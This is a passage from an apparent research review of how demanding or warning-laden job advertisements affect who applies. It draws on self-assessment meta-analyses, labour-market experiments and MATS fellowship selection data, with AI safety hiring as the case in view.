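| Ability or task | Correlation | How often the more self-assured of two people is abler |
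|---|---|---|
| Language competence | 0.63 | 72% |
| All 22 meta-analyses | 0.29 | 59% |
| Vocational skills | 0.26 | 58% |
| Work that other people judge subjectively | 0.22 | 57% |
| Highly complex tasks | 0.20 | 56% |
| Nonverbal skills, such as spotting lies | 0.09 | 53% |

Zell and Krizan attribute much of this variation to feedback. Language learners constantly find out whether others understand them, and there is usually a right answer. People who judge from someone's face whether he is lying seldom learn if they were right, so they can be bad at it all their lives without noticing. Some of the differences may come from measurement instead. Supervisors' ratings are noisy, which makes employees look less self-aware than they are. In ten meta-analyses, correcting for measurement error raised the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.35.

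Self-ratings of a specific skill correlated with performance at 0.28 on average, compared with 0.18 for ratings of broader ability. "Can you debug a training run?" should therefore help readers judge their suitability better than "Are you one of the world's best engineers?" Taking a test barely helped people judge how good they were at it, perhaps because people with a low opinion of themselves find a task harder than others who do equally well. An employer that publishes a sample problem should also publish the solution, or readers may judge themselves by how hard the problem felt.

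None of the 22 meta-analyses focused on research jobs, but safety research has several features that went with low correlations. The work is complex, other people judge its quality, and researchers may wait years to learn whether a line of work mattered. If they are trying to prevent a disaster and none happens, they still may not know whether they helped. Engineers get faster feedback, since their code often fails visibly. A reasonable guess is that *r* is around 0.2 for promise as a researcher and somewhat higher for engineering skill. This guess is rough because the figures for complex tasks come from only two meta-analyses. If *r* is 0.2 and only the top tenth of readers by self-assessment apply, about one in five readers at the 99th percentile of ability will apply.

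The correlation also depends on how much the readers differ in ability. Suppose it is 0.29 in one group. In a second group, where abilities are twice as spread out but self-ratings respond to ability in the same way, it would be about 0.52. If abilities were half as spread out, it would be only 0.15. A demanding message may therefore separate complete beginners from experts fairly well but separate serious candidates from each other poorly.

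A correlation doesn't show whether people rate themselves too high or too low on average. If all readers overrated themselves by the same amount, an employer could compensate by overstating its requirements by that amount. But with correlations this low, people's errors vary widely, and an exaggeration large enough to correct for the most overconfident readers would deter many who had judged themselves accurately.

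### Strong performers who stayed out and weak ones who went in

Niederle and Vesterlund's tournament experiment, which found that men chose to compete about twice as often as women, also shows how well the students sorted themselves by ability. Before choosing, they had all competed in one tournament but did not know how they had ranked. To maximize expected pay, those who had solved at least 14 problems should have competed and those who had solved 12 or fewer should not have. For the ten students who had solved exactly 13, the choice made almost no difference to expected pay.

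| Choice that lowered expected pay | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Solved 14 or more but stayed out | 8 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Solved 12 or fewer but competed | 9 of 24 | 14 of 22 |

Taking men and women together, 13 of the 24 strong performers (54%) competed, as did 23 of the 46 weaker ones (50%), so self-selection barely raised the proportion of strong performers among those who competed. Students who had solved 11 or fewer had at most about a 6% chance of winning, yet 11 of the 18 men and 5 of the 17 women in that group competed.

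Thirty of the 40 men believed they had come first in their group, and eight of them were right. Seventeen of the 40 women believed the same, and eight of them were right. Women who thought they had come first were correct about half the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for men.

These beliefs explained part of the gap between men and women. Women were 38 percentage points less likely to compete than men with the same scores, and adjusting for the rank students thought they had achieved reduced the gap to 28 points. Niederle and Vesterlund also asked students whether they wanted to enter an earlier score in a tournament, which was a similar gamble but did not require them to perform again under pressure. Adjusting for that choice as well left a gap of 16 points, which they attributed to women's greater dislike of performing in a competition.

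Confidence may have mattered more than these figures suggest. Buser (2025), in *Gender differences in willingness to compete*, describes Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv's criticism that the measure of confidence was too crude. Someone who is 95% sure of being first and someone who is 40% sure may both give "first" as their best guess, so adjusting for the guess leaves much of the difference in confidence unaccounted for. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv found no remaining gender gap in a larger sample with better measures of performance, confidence and attitudes to risk. Buser concludes that a taste for competition exists as a separate trait, but that the evidence that men and women differ in it is less conclusive.

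A study of eighty students doing sums is also weak evidence about recruitment. Markowsky and Beblo (2022), in *When do we observe a gender gap in competition entry?*, pooled 110 studies and found an average gap of 13 percentage points, about a third of the gap in the original study. The gap was largest among students doing mathematics in laboratories and almost negligible in settings closer to real life. Many people who consider technical AI safety work were recently mathematics or computer science students, so the laboratory results may apply more to them than to most job-seekers.

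### Equal scores, different descriptions

In *The Gender Gap in Self-Promotion*, Exley and Kessler (2019) gave online workers a test of 20 mathematics and science questions. Women averaged 9.9 correct answers and men 9.3, but women believed they had answered 8.8 correctly, while men believed they had answered 11.1. Even people who know their exact score can disagree about whether it was good.

In one version, the workers rated themselves from 0 to 100 on several statements, knowing that a potential employer might see one of the answers. Women rated themselves 13 points lower on "I performed well on the test" than men with the same score did. Women were also 15 points less willing to apply for a job that required doing well on such a test. When Exley and Kessler then told everyone their score and how it compared with other people's, the gaps narrowed to 7 and 11 points.

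The remaining gaps were about as large when no employer would see the answers, so they did not come from a reluctance to boast. They also persisted when people were told how others with the same score had rated themselves. But men and women rated themselves about equally on a verbal test, and the gap was small or absent when they rated someone else's mathematics and science score. Exley and Kessler suggest that stereotypes about who is good at mathematics and science affect how people see their own results. In a survey of more than 10,000 school pupils, they found the gap as early as the sixth grade, at about age 11 or 12.

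An applicant who knows her score is in the top fifth may therefore still hesitate over an advertisement that asks for "excellent" mathematical skills. The Upwork invitation described earlier avoided this problem by stating the required score. Exley and Kessler's participants knew their scores but had to decide for themselves what "well" meant.

These results don't show that men are generally overconfident and women underconfident. In *Men Are from Mars, and Women Too* (2022), Oriana Bandiera and colleagues pooled two decades of experiments and found that both sexes typically overrate themselves. They could not rule out that men and women are equally overconfident on average.

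### Telling people how good they are

If able people stay away because they underrate themselves, telling them they are able should change what they do. In *Confidence in Ability and Job Search*, Massenkoff, Tadjfar and Wang (2023) studied software engineers on a website that offers practice interviews with professionals. When an engineer's score passed a threshold, the website usually sent a message calling the engineer one of its "best-performing users" and let them book real interviews with companies. Engineers just above and just below the threshold were about equally good, so differences in what they did next were probably due to the message and the access to real interviews.

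Engineers who got both were about 20 percentage points more likely to change jobs within a year, and more of them worked at top technology companies. The effects were concentrated among people who had less than five years' experience and came from lower-ranked universities, who presumably had the least evidence of how good they were. However, when the researchers compared only engineers close to the threshold, the effect on changing jobs ranged from 9 to 22 points depending on the method, and the lower estimates could easily be due to chance.

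It is hard to separate the effect of the compliment from the effect of the interviews that came with it. Tadjfar reports on her website that more than 85% of the job changes happened outside the platform, and the researchers take this as a sign that the engineers became more ambitious. That is plausible, but preparing for interviews on the platform could also have helped the engineers do well in interviews elsewhere. The study recorded where people worked but not where they applied, and the researchers had not yet measured the engineers' confidence, though they planned to.

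The platform's records suggest that these engineers were modest, though their interviewers may instead have been generous. After practice interviews, the engineers rated their own performance 2.5 out of 4 on average, while the interviewers gave them 2.9 for coding, 2.8 for problem solving and 3.3 for communication.

*Feedback, Confidence and Job Search Behavior* (Tekleselassie, Witte and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that changed only what job-seekers knew about how their reasoning ability compared with others'. The researchers recruited 2,537 people in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia, who had applied for jobs through a recruitment agency. Everyone took a 20-question reasoning test and estimated how many out of ten similar job-seekers would do worse. About two-thirds ranked themselves too high. Two weeks later, the researchers phoned a randomly chosen half and told them their actual rank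 and whether it was better or worse than they had expected.

When the study ended, about six weeks after the phone call, people who had underrated themselves were searching harder than similar people who had received no feedback. This group also included the 9% of participants who had guessed their rank correctly. They had sent about 1.3 more applications, were searching on 0.36 more days a week, and scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on an overall index of search effort. For people who had overrated themselves, the difference was 0.02 standard deviations, or practically zero.

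Overconfident people had taken in only a little of the bad news. Without feedback, their estimates were wrong by an average of 4.7 places out of ten, and hearing their true rank reduced the error by only half a place. The error also fell by half a place among people who had underrated themselves, but from an average of only 2.3. At the end of the study, 58% of the underconfident remembered the rank they had heard, compared with 40% of the overconfident, though the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for ability and other characteristics.

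### What this implies for deterring weak applicants

Among weak applicants, employers most want to deter those who overrate themselves, since people who know they are weak are less likely to apply. In Ethiopia, job seekers who overrated themselves were told by phone that they personally had done worse than they expected, and they kept searching as hard as before. A general remark about the high standard of applicants is unlikely to affect such people more.

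Suppose an advertisement would attract 100 able people who underrate themselves and 100 weak people who overrate themselves. If a sterner version deterred 30 of each, half of the applicants would still be able. If it deterred 30 of the able people and only 5 of the weak ones, the able share would fall to 42%. The applicant model above can't produce this result, because it assumes a message raises the cutoff equally for everyone.

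The Ethiopian experiment doesn't show that real advertisements work this way. It changed people's opinion of themselves, while a demanding message mainly changes their opinion of the job. It also measured how hard they searched for work overall, and someone who learns that they are weaker than they thought may have reason to apply for more jobs, because each application is less likely to succeed. With unemployment in Ethiopian cities close to 20%, many participants could hardly risk searching less, whereas an engineer with a comfortable job may be easier to discourage.

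Two South African experiments suggest that learning they are less skilled than they thought can lead people to apply for different jobs without applying for fewer. In *Jobseekers' Beliefs about Comparative Advantage and (Mis)Directed Search*, Kiss, Garlick and colleagues (2023) told young job-seekers how they ranked in communication, numeracy and, in the larger experiment, several other skills. Most had overestimated their skills, and the results lowered their self-assessments on average. They searched about as much as before, but applied more often for jobs that needed their stronger skill. In the larger experiment, with 4,389 people, those who received their results were earning roughly 25% more a few months later than those who didn't.

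An employer who wants fewer unsuitable applications may therefore do better to describe the skills a job needs than to stress how good everyone else is. People who lack those skills would have somewhere better to apply, and they wouldn't have to accept that they are less able in general. Belot (2025), in *Job search online*, registered a trial in New York State designed to test something closer to an actual demanding message. The plan was to give about 1,700 job-seekers information about the competition for jobs and study how overconfidence affects their response.

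### Confidence as a useful trait

Some employers may want self-assurance even in people without the ability to support it, though this report has so far treated that combination as a defect. A self-assured researcher may keep going through a year of failed experiments, work on a problem that colleagues think is hopeless, or tell a senior manager that a model isn't safe to release. A message that attracts self-assured people could therefore be useful to these employers even if it did little to select for ability.

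There is some evidence that confidence helps people perform. One of the meta-analyses in Zell and Krizan's synthesis found a correlation of 0.34 between performance at work and self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can carry out a task. Part of that correlation may arise because people who expect to succeed try harder, not because they judge themselves accurately. But the measured correlations already include any such benefit, and they are modest. The main exception is any benefit from behaviour that supervisors overlook or dislike. A boss may well give a low rating to an employee who keeps objecting, even when the objections are right.

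Tekleselassie and colleagues provide more direct support, because they raised some people's confidence at random and those people then searched harder. Those who had been willing to pay for the feedback were also more likely to have a job by the end, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. But these people had been underrating themselves and the feedback made their beliefs more accurate, so it doesn't follow that people benefit from overrating themselves. If persistence simply rose and fell with confidence, the overconfident should also have searched a little less once they thought less of themselves. They didn't, and neither did Kiss and colleagues' participants.

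Confident people also tend to get ahead. Adamecz-Völgyi and Shure (2022), in *The gender gap in top jobs*, found that men's greater overconfidence accounted for 5–11% of the gap between men and women in holding a top job at age 42. In Exley and Kessler's experiment, employers paid more to workers who described their own performance more favourably. Both results concern getting a job or higher pay, and they would occur even if confidence were useless in the work, provided employers mistook it for ability. The Varsity's *Self insight is not as important as your teachers have said* (2019) describes a large study of general well-being, which found no support for any of five theories linking people's adjustment to how favourable or accurate their self-views are.

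Some of what employers admire in confident people may be competitiveness. Buser reports that people who call themselves competitive tend to have different careers from people who don't, even after adjusting for confidence, willingness to take risks and broad personality traits. An employer that wants drive could therefore look for it directly, though it should be careful about which kind. Enjoying competition goes with extraversion and emotional stability, while a strong need to win goes with narcissism and a readiness to manipulate others.

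None of these studies measured whether self-assured researchers persist longer with difficult problems or speak up more often about danger. Researchers may not need a high opinion of their own talent to do either. The Swedish developer who visited the Singularity Institute persisted despite serious doubts about his talent. Someone who objects to a decision needs confidence in a particular argument, which is different from believing they are one of the best researchers in the world. A person who thinks they are average may still be sure they have found a mistake in a colleague's experiment.

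Employers can also look directly for persistence and willingness to dissent. They can ask applicants about a project that went badly for months, or give them a flawed safety plan from a senior researcher and see whether they criticise it. Employers would learn more about these traits from either method than from an applicant's decision to answer a call for geniuses.

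## Warnings of hardship and costly applications

If a job is hard, applicants deserve to know, so employers can defend a forbidding advertisement even if it doesn't select the most able people. Someone who abandons a doctorate or moves to another continent for a safety job, and then finds the work unbearable, loses far more than someone who never applied. The employer loses months of training and perhaps, as Muehlhauser feared, control over dangerous knowledge. A frank warning might prevent such mistakes, and it might appeal most to people who care enough about the work to put up with the hardship.

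Organisational psychologists have been testing this idea since the 1950s.

### Realistic job previews

A realistic job preview is recruitment material, usually a booklet, video or talk, that describes a job's drawbacks as well as its attractions. In an early study, insurance agents who read a realistic booklet before accepting the job had 30% less turnover in their first six months than agents who read the ordinary one. *Too Legit to Quit* (Solove, 2015) reviews the research that followed, including four explanations that the psychologist John Wanous proposed for why previews might reduce turnover. Unsuited people might drop out, while those who stayed might be less disappointed because they expected less, might prepare themselves for the stress, and might trust an employer that had been honest with them. Only the first explanation involves self-selection, since the other three effects could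 occur even if the same people took the job.

Later research found much smaller effects than the insurance study. *Effects of realistic job previews on multiple organizational outcomes* (Phillips, 1998) pooled 40 studies and found a correlation of −0.05 between seeing a preview and leaving the job for any reason, and −0.06 for leaving voluntarily. According to Solove, a 2011 meta-analysis by Earnest, Allen and Landis put these figures at −0.04 and −0.07. If about half of new staff would otherwise leave in a given period, correlations of this size mean roughly four to seven fewer departures per hundred people. Phillips also found a correlation of 0.05 with performance, so someone who had seen a preview would outperform someone who hadn't about 53% of the time.

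A preview costs little to make, so a company that hires hundreds of people a year might well find these gains worthwhile, but a safety team that hires two would never notice them. The effects seem to be larger in complex and managerial jobs and among college-educated people, which describes much of AI safety, but even there the evidence gives no reason to expect a dramatic improvement.

Employers also have an ethical reason to be honest. Buckley and colleagues argued in 1997 that they have a duty to give applicants realistic information even if it doesn't reduce turnover. An applicant who is about to give up another job has a strong claim to know the drawbacks.

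### Who drops out after a warning

Previews usually reach people who have already applied, so those who drop out are withdrawing from the process or refusing an offer. The meta-analyses disagree about whether previews make dropping out more common. Phillips found that people who saw previews were less likely to drop out of recruitment, while Solove reports that Earnest and colleagues, like an earlier team in 1985, found more self-selection. Neither result shows whether the people who left would have been good at the job.

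One field experiment suggests why the average effect might combine opposite reactions. Meglino and colleagues showed a randomly chosen group of applicants for prison-officer jobs a video designed to lower their expectations. Of the 1,117 qualified people who received an offer, 358 accepted. Those who saw the video were less likely to accept if they already had some exposure to the job, but more likely to if they had none. Perhaps those with no exposure had imagined something worse than what they saw, or took the employer's frankness as a good sign.

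Readers of an AI safety advertisement probably differ in the same way. Someone who has worked through a rushed model release knows what "stressful" means and may decide against doing it again, while a student has to guess. If an employer wants experienced people, its warning could therefore mainly deter them.

Evidence on timing also casts doubt on the idea that previews work by putting people off. Earnest and colleagues found that previews reduced turnover slightly more when new staff received them after being hired, although Phillips had found the opposite. A preview given after hiring can't improve the applicant pool, so any benefit must come from something else, such as preparation or trust. QIC-WD's *Realistic Job Previews*, a 2020 review for American child welfare agencies, favours the explanation that previews make an employer seem honest and caring. It also notes that they make the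 employer less attractive, and advises caution where applicants are scarce.

This research offers little support for opening a recruitment page with a sentence meant to scare people away. Most of the studies tested balanced descriptions of ordinary jobs, often delivered in person, which differ from such a page in tone and timing.

### A less flattering success rate

A British experiment comes closer to testing a demanding message, because it changed what people read before they applied. For *Breaking Gender Barriers*, Delfino (2024) worked with an organisation that recruits for a two-year social work programme. In 2017, people who had registered an interest received an email inviting them to apply. Some read that 89% of participants in a past cohort had received "commendable or excellent" feedback on their work with families, while others read that 66% had. Both figures were true, because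 they came from different selections of the organisation's records.

The aim was to attract men, who are a minority in social work. About 59% of men applied after seeing the lower figure, compared with 52% after seeing the higher one. According to Delfino's working paper, applicants in the 66% group were also more likely to receive an offer, as the table shows. The last row is for an ordinary email that gave no success rate, and its offer figures are calculated from the differences she reports.

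| Success rate in the email | Men who applied, per 100 registered | Men offered a job, per 100 registered |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 52 | 5 |
| 66% | 59 | 9 |
| None given | 53 | About 10 |

Men hired from the 66% group also did about a quarter of a standard deviation better in assessments over the next two years, and were no more likely to quit. That comparison involves only 43 men, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

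Delfino argues that the lower figure made talent seem to matter more. In a separate survey, people who rated their own ability below average expected to rank about as high as everyone else when they saw 89%, but lower when they saw 66%. A weak applicant has little reason to fear a job where nearly everyone succeeds, while a strong applicant may see more room to be useful in one where a third of people fall short of the top grades.

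This result supports the defenders of demanding messages. The less comforting message drew more male applicants, and the additional applicants seem to have been able. They also don't seem to have been especially confident, since the effect was concentrated among men who were uncertain how well people perform in such jobs. Delfino's figure seems to have changed how much people thought ability would matter in the job, rather than just raising the cutoff for applying, as in the applicant model. Such a change can attract able readers and deter weaker ones at the same time.

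However, most of the difference in offers came from the poor result for the 89% figure, and the 66% figure produced no more offers than leaving the statistic out. The comparison with the ordinary email isn't clean, because the other emails also included a photograph of a social worker. The safest conclusion is that employers should avoid implying that nearly everyone succeeds, not that they should emphasise failure. Muehlhauser's suggestion that almost nobody on Earth met his conditions was also far more forbidding than a 66% figure, and could have had a different effect.

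### Reassurance in Malawi

In *Distorted Signals and Evaluator Bias*, Fleischman and Saxena (2025) tested a reassuring recruitment message in Malawi, where a nonprofit that trains and lends money to farmers was hiring field officers in 59 areas. In every area, readers learned that four out of five officers had found it easier than expected to engage with farmers and earn the community's respect. In 29 randomly chosen areas, the nonprofit gave this figure separately for women and men, showing that it employed both and that both had the same experience.

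The figure was accurate but selective. In the staff survey it came from, 46% of men and 41% of women said the job as a whole was harder than they had expected. Just over half said the same about cycling between farmers, often on muddy roads. A realistic preview would have mentioned the cycling. Because readers in all 59 areas saw the flattering figure, the experiment can't show the effect of a franker message.

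The study does show that a friendly message can backfire later in the process. The version with separate figures may have attracted slightly more women, though the increase could have been due to chance. The women who applied were about as qualified as those elsewhere, but the nonprofit hired fewer women in the areas where it used this version. Its staff had shortlisted less qualified women, who then did worse in the tests and interviews.

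Fleischman and Saxena think the message encouraged weaker female applicants to put more effort into showing soft skills, for instance by listing a second reference. They also think the staff gave such details too much weight when judging women. They tested part of this explanation by asking the staff to rate altered versions of real applications. A second reference improved the ratings of women who couldn't speak English, but it improved men's ratings only if they could speak it. The job required English, and the nonprofit used it for tests and interviews. The ratings fit the explanation, though it is still partly a guess about what the applicants were trying to do.

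An AI safety employer has as much reason to check how its reviewers judge applications as how it words its recruitment messages. A message that encourages people with doubts may change both whether they apply and what they write. If reviewers reward enthusiasm from some applicants and technical work from others, the employer could attract good candidates and still shortlist the wrong ones.

### Whether ambition drives out commitment

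Another argument for stressing sacrifice is that good pay and prospects attract the wrong people. Zambia's government worried about this in 2010, when it created a new kind of community health worker. It wanted skilled recruits but feared that people who came for a civil-service career would care less about their neighbours.

In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned one of two recruitment posters to each of 48 districts. Half the districts got a poster about gaining skills and moving up to jobs such as nurse or clinical officer, and the other half got one that read "Want to serve your community?" and described helping family and neighbours. The required qualifications were the same. Everyone who got the job then trained together for a year and learned about the same career opportunities, so later differences in their work should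 reflect who had joined.

The careers poster attracted applicants with better school results. Their average exam score was 24.8, compared with 23.3 in the other districts, and they had passed more science subjects. They were also more ambitious. On average they seemed somewhat less devoted to the community, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Among the applicants with the best exam results, there was no sign of a difference in devotion.

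Ashraf and colleagues explain this by what applicants give up. Suppose the job's pay and prospects are worth 10 to everyone, and helping the community is worth up to another 5, depending on how much a person cares. Nobody with an alternative worth more than 15 will apply. If better prospects raise the 10 to 13, someone with an alternative worth 15 will apply even if helping is worth only 2 to them, which is the loss of commitment the government feared. But someone with an alternative worth 18 will now apply too, if helping is worth the full 5 to them. The most able applicants usually have the best alternatives, so those who apply anyway must care a great deal about helping.

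The quality of the staff therefore also depends on how the employer chooses among applicants. Picking at random would produce more capable but less committed staff. Zambia's selection panels mostly chose people with strong exam results, and so got more capable staff who were just as committed. The recruits from the careers districts made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, 30% more women gave birth at a health centre, and the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower.

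These impressive results weaken the claim that an employer has to emphasize sacrifice to attract dedicated people. In AI safety, applicants' other job options could make this conclusion stronger or weaker. Machine-learning researchers often have lucrative alternatives, which should strengthen the reasoning about able applicants. But they can also move easily from a safety team to better-paid work on making models more capable. Recruiting ambitious people may be safer when they have few such alternatives, as was the case for the Zambian recruits. By 2019, only five of the original 307 had applied for higher training.

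The experiment also compared two attractive messages and didn't test a warning of long hours or a demand for total devotion. Its results therefore don't rule out that such a demand would attract committed people whom neither poster reached.

### Paying people to apply

Employers can also deter people by making the application burdensome, in the hope that only serious candidates will finish. Abebe, Caria and Ortiz-Ospina tested the opposite approach in Addis Ababa by paying people to apply. According to J-PAL's *Attracting Talented Workers by Reducing Application Costs in Ethiopia*, 4,689 people telephoned about a clerical job with a monthly wage of 1,600 birr, about $74. The researchers randomly offered a third of the callers 100 birr, about $4.50, if they came to take the employer's tests. They told another third that the job paid twice as much.

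Without either offer, 41% of callers applied. The small payment raised this by 11.5 percentage points and the doubled wage by 18.7. The small payment also raised the average quality of applicants, measured by a test of cognitive ability and by past grades. Quality should have fallen if burdensome applications deterred mainly weak candidates, because the payment removed some of the burden. The doubled wage also attracted people with higher cognitive ability, but for one month of employment it cost 16 times as much as the small payment.

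The improvement came mainly from women, the unemployed and people with little experience, groups that employers might expect to be weaker. When the researchers asked local managers to predict the test scores of applicants who had received the payment, 66% guessed too low.

*The Selection of Talent* attributes the result to who is still looking for work. Able people who find it easy to apply get jobs quickly and stop looking. The able people still looking are more often those who struggle with each application, so any added burden deters them first.

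A bus fare in Addis Ababa is a very different obstacle from an evening spent on a research proposal. A difficult technical task may be useful because able people find it easier, but ability doesn't make it easier to find unpaid hours alongside a full-time job or a small child. An AI safety employer with a long trial task could pay a randomly chosen half of its applicants to complete it and compare the two groups' results. If the paid group did at least as well on average, the unpaid version was losing good people for no benefit.

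### Information, cost and belonging

The experimental results are easier to reconcile given that a warning can have three effects at once. It can give readers accurate information about the job, make applying more unpleasant or expensive, and shape their idea of who belongs there. A good warning gives readers a lot of accurate information and has little of the other two effects, unless the added burden is lighter for suitable people.

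Altman's advertisement for a head of preparedness warned that the job would be stressful. Any experienced readers would expect that of a senior job managing catastrophic risks, so they would learn little from the word alone. Solove cites a proposal from 1988 that a job preview should be accurate, specific, broad, credible and about things that matter. An employer could meet that standard by telling applicants how many weekends the last person in the job worked, how often the company overruled them and why they left. Applicants would believe this more readily from someone who had done the job than from a recruiter or a chief executive.

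Employers could leave most of these details for a conversation before the offer. Applicants would then learn the drawbacks while they could still refuse, and the employer wouldn't have put off people who had to guess what "stressful" meant. Anything that would rule out many readers immediately, such as regular night work, belongs in the advertisement so that they don't apply needlessly.

A demand for total commitment, such as Safe Superintelligence's call for people who would focus on its goal "and nothing else", is even less informative. Readers can't tell whether it rules out a family, a second research interest or a holiday. Agreeing to it requires no immediate sacrifice, so an ambitious person who plans to leave in a year can apply as easily as a devoted one. Readers who take promises seriously are the most likely to hesitate. Requiring a real sacrifice can better separate devoted applicants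 from those who plan to leave, as in Salop and Salop's example of low starting pay that rises with service, but Zambia's experience suggests that poor terms could also lose able people who care just as much.

Applicants may read such a demand more as a sign of who belongs. A parent might conclude that everyone on the team is young and unattached, and decide that they wouldn't fit in, even if they could do the work well in normal hours. Delfino's experiment shows that people can read the same information differently depending on what surrounds it. The 66% figure didn't discourage women on average, but fewer women applied when it appeared beside a photograph of a man than when it appeared beside a photograph of a woman. Delfino reports in her summary of the study that women who saw the man's photograph were more likely to think the employer preferred men, and that they also thought the job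 was harder when the photograph appeared with the 66% figure.

A safety employer that needs commitment for a practical reason can state the reason and the commitment it needs. If a project would suffer badly when someone left halfway through, the employer might require three years or a long notice period. Potential applicants know roughly whether they can promise three years, without having to decide whether the job will be their life's work.

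## Who applies and who is hired in AI safety

AI safety fellowships reject most applicants. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first held open applications. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the most detailed figures, which are for summer 2026. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed a first screen by a language model. Language models then scored their materials more closely, and 804 people went on to apply to particular mentors. The mentors put 189 of them on their ranked lists. MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7% of all applicants, and waitlisted the other 63.

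SPAR, another research training programme, received 6,000 applications for one round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos (2026), which runs the programme, expected to accept well over 500 people. The number of strong applications had also grown, but more slowly than the total.

Jobs can be just as competitive. Marius Hobbhahn applied to several AI safety organisations in 2022, received no offers, and later ran hiring rounds at Apollo Research. He wrote in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023) that there were far more good applicants than positions. Employers could therefore choose people who would be useful almost from the first day, whereas other industries expect to spend months training a new hire.

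Yet some employers can't find enough people. Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, extended a deadline in May 2026 because of "insufficient applications", according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. One of its technical grantmakers writes in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that they were the only candidate left when they got the offer. In a later hiring round for three or four of these jobs, the grantmaker doubted that enough people would meet the bar, and thought the main reason was that fewer people apply than one might expect.

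So the field may be both crowded and short of people, depending on the job.

### Men and women at each stage

An organisation may employ few women because few applied or because women who applied were selected less often. Only figures for each stage can show which happened. MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives figures for two stages, the application and the mentors' decision about who was good enough. The percentages of applicants below exclude people whose gender MATS did not know.

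| MATS cohort | Women among applicants | Women who passed the mentors' bar | Men who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24% | 14 of 126 (11.1%) | 31 of 377 (8.2%) |
| 8 | 27% | 12 of 228 (5.3%) | 42 of 597 (7.0%) |
| 9 | 29% | 21 of 205 (10.2%) | 45 of 484 (9.3%) |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 31% | 30 of 430 (7.0%) | 76 of 918 (8.3%) |

Across the four cohorts combined, 7.8% of women and 8.2% of men passed, so most fellows were men because most applicants were. Mentors may still have slightly favoured either group, since the margin of error on the difference is about two percentage points either way. Seven of the 70 non-binary applicants passed, but that group is too small to compare with the others.

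For comparison, women earned about a fifth of AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2021, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Women therefore make up a larger share of the people MATS attracts than of new AI PhDs. The comparison makes MATS look somewhat better than it should, because its pool also includes people interested in policy, and many of its applicants have no doctorate and aren't working towards one.

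Under the applicant model, modest people who apply despite their doubts should pass more often, but women did not. This is a weak test when self-assessment is a poor guide to ability. If the two have a correlation of 0.3, a group that rated itself 0.3 standard deviations lower would pass only about one percentage point more often, even if the mentors judged perfectly. The MATS figures can't rule out an effect that small, but they do count against a much larger one, unless mentors also undervalued the women.

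Women's share of applicants also rose as the pool grew from 878 to about 2,200. More competition should make applying look more daunting, and in the model a more daunting message lowers the modest group's share. Perhaps readers didn't notice the competition, or something else attracted women faster than the competition deterred them. Gender is missing for about 40% of applicants, so a change in who answered the question could also explain some of the rise.

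MATS also looked at race, but small groups and missing answers made those results hard to interpret. They neither support nor refute the common claim that people from ethnic minorities rule themselves out of AI safety.

### Newcomers, insiders and people who try again

Selection does seem to favour people who are already close to the field. For applicants to its empirical research track, MATS (2026) calculated a composite score as

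0.50 × *m* × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

where *m* is 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the mentors' work, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.6 if it is distant. Suppose two people get identical marks on all three components, but one comes from a distant field. That person's composite is 20% lower. The penalty may be fair, since someone who has done similar work can start sooner. It is also a reason why programmes might end up with few people from unusual backgrounds however welcoming their advertisements are.

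MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who didn't. Favouritism can't explain the whole gap, because people with such a referee have often done safety work, and many applicants didn't get far enough in the process to supply any references. Among empirical-track applicants who reached the mentors, having an AI safety referee only modestly predicted success.

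MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of people who had applied before, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants made up about a quarter of the pool but nearly half of those whom mentors ranked. Most of their advantage came in the earlier stages, and it shrank considerably among people who reached the mentors.

This is encouraging for anyone who has been rejected once, but it doesn't mean that a typical rejected applicant would do well by reapplying. Those who reapply may have come close the first time or improved in the months between. They also didn't take the rejection as proof that they lacked ability. Equally able people who did take it that way and gave up would be missing from the figures, so the process may partly reward persistence.

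### How much a rejection tells you

Hobbhahn thought that each organisation that rejected him had chosen correctly, because he often knew the person it picked and could see that they were a better fit. After running 70 to 100 interviews, he concluded that hiring in the field was mostly meritocratic and that an interviewer can quickly find the limits of someone's expertise with a good question. He acknowledged that luck played some part and that an applicant could be among the five best and still probably be rejected.

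Selection looks less effective in the MATS figures, at least selection on paper. In three successive cohorts, the information in people's applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of them. A timed coding test predicted those ratings even less well. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that a randomly chosen applicant who had passed the mentors' bar had a higher test score than a randomly chosen applicant who hadn't between 70% and 78% of the time. But among the fellows, the correlation between test scores and mentors' ratings ranged from −0.18 to 0.02.

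MATS took this as a reason to stop relying on the test. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because mentors rated only the people they had admitted. Someone admitted with a low coding score must usually have impressed the mentors in another way, which hides any advantage that coding ability gives. Each comparison also included only 57 to 71 fellows. To find out whether the test works, MATS would have to admit some people regardless of their scores.

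Hobbhahn's and MATS's findings are compatible, because Hobbhahn was judging interviews and MATS was analysing applications. Both imply that people rejected on their application learn fairly little about how good they are. Those who conclude that they aren't cut out for research are adding their own noisy judgement to the noisy judgement that rejected them.

### AI-written applications

Many applicants seem to let AI write their essays. MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that a detector flagged at least one answer as AI-generated for 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%). The detector flagged about half of the essays on technical governance, but only 7% to 12% of the writing samples, which people may have written earlier for other purposes. Detectors make mistakes, particularly on text by people who write in a second language and use an AI tool to tidy their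 English.

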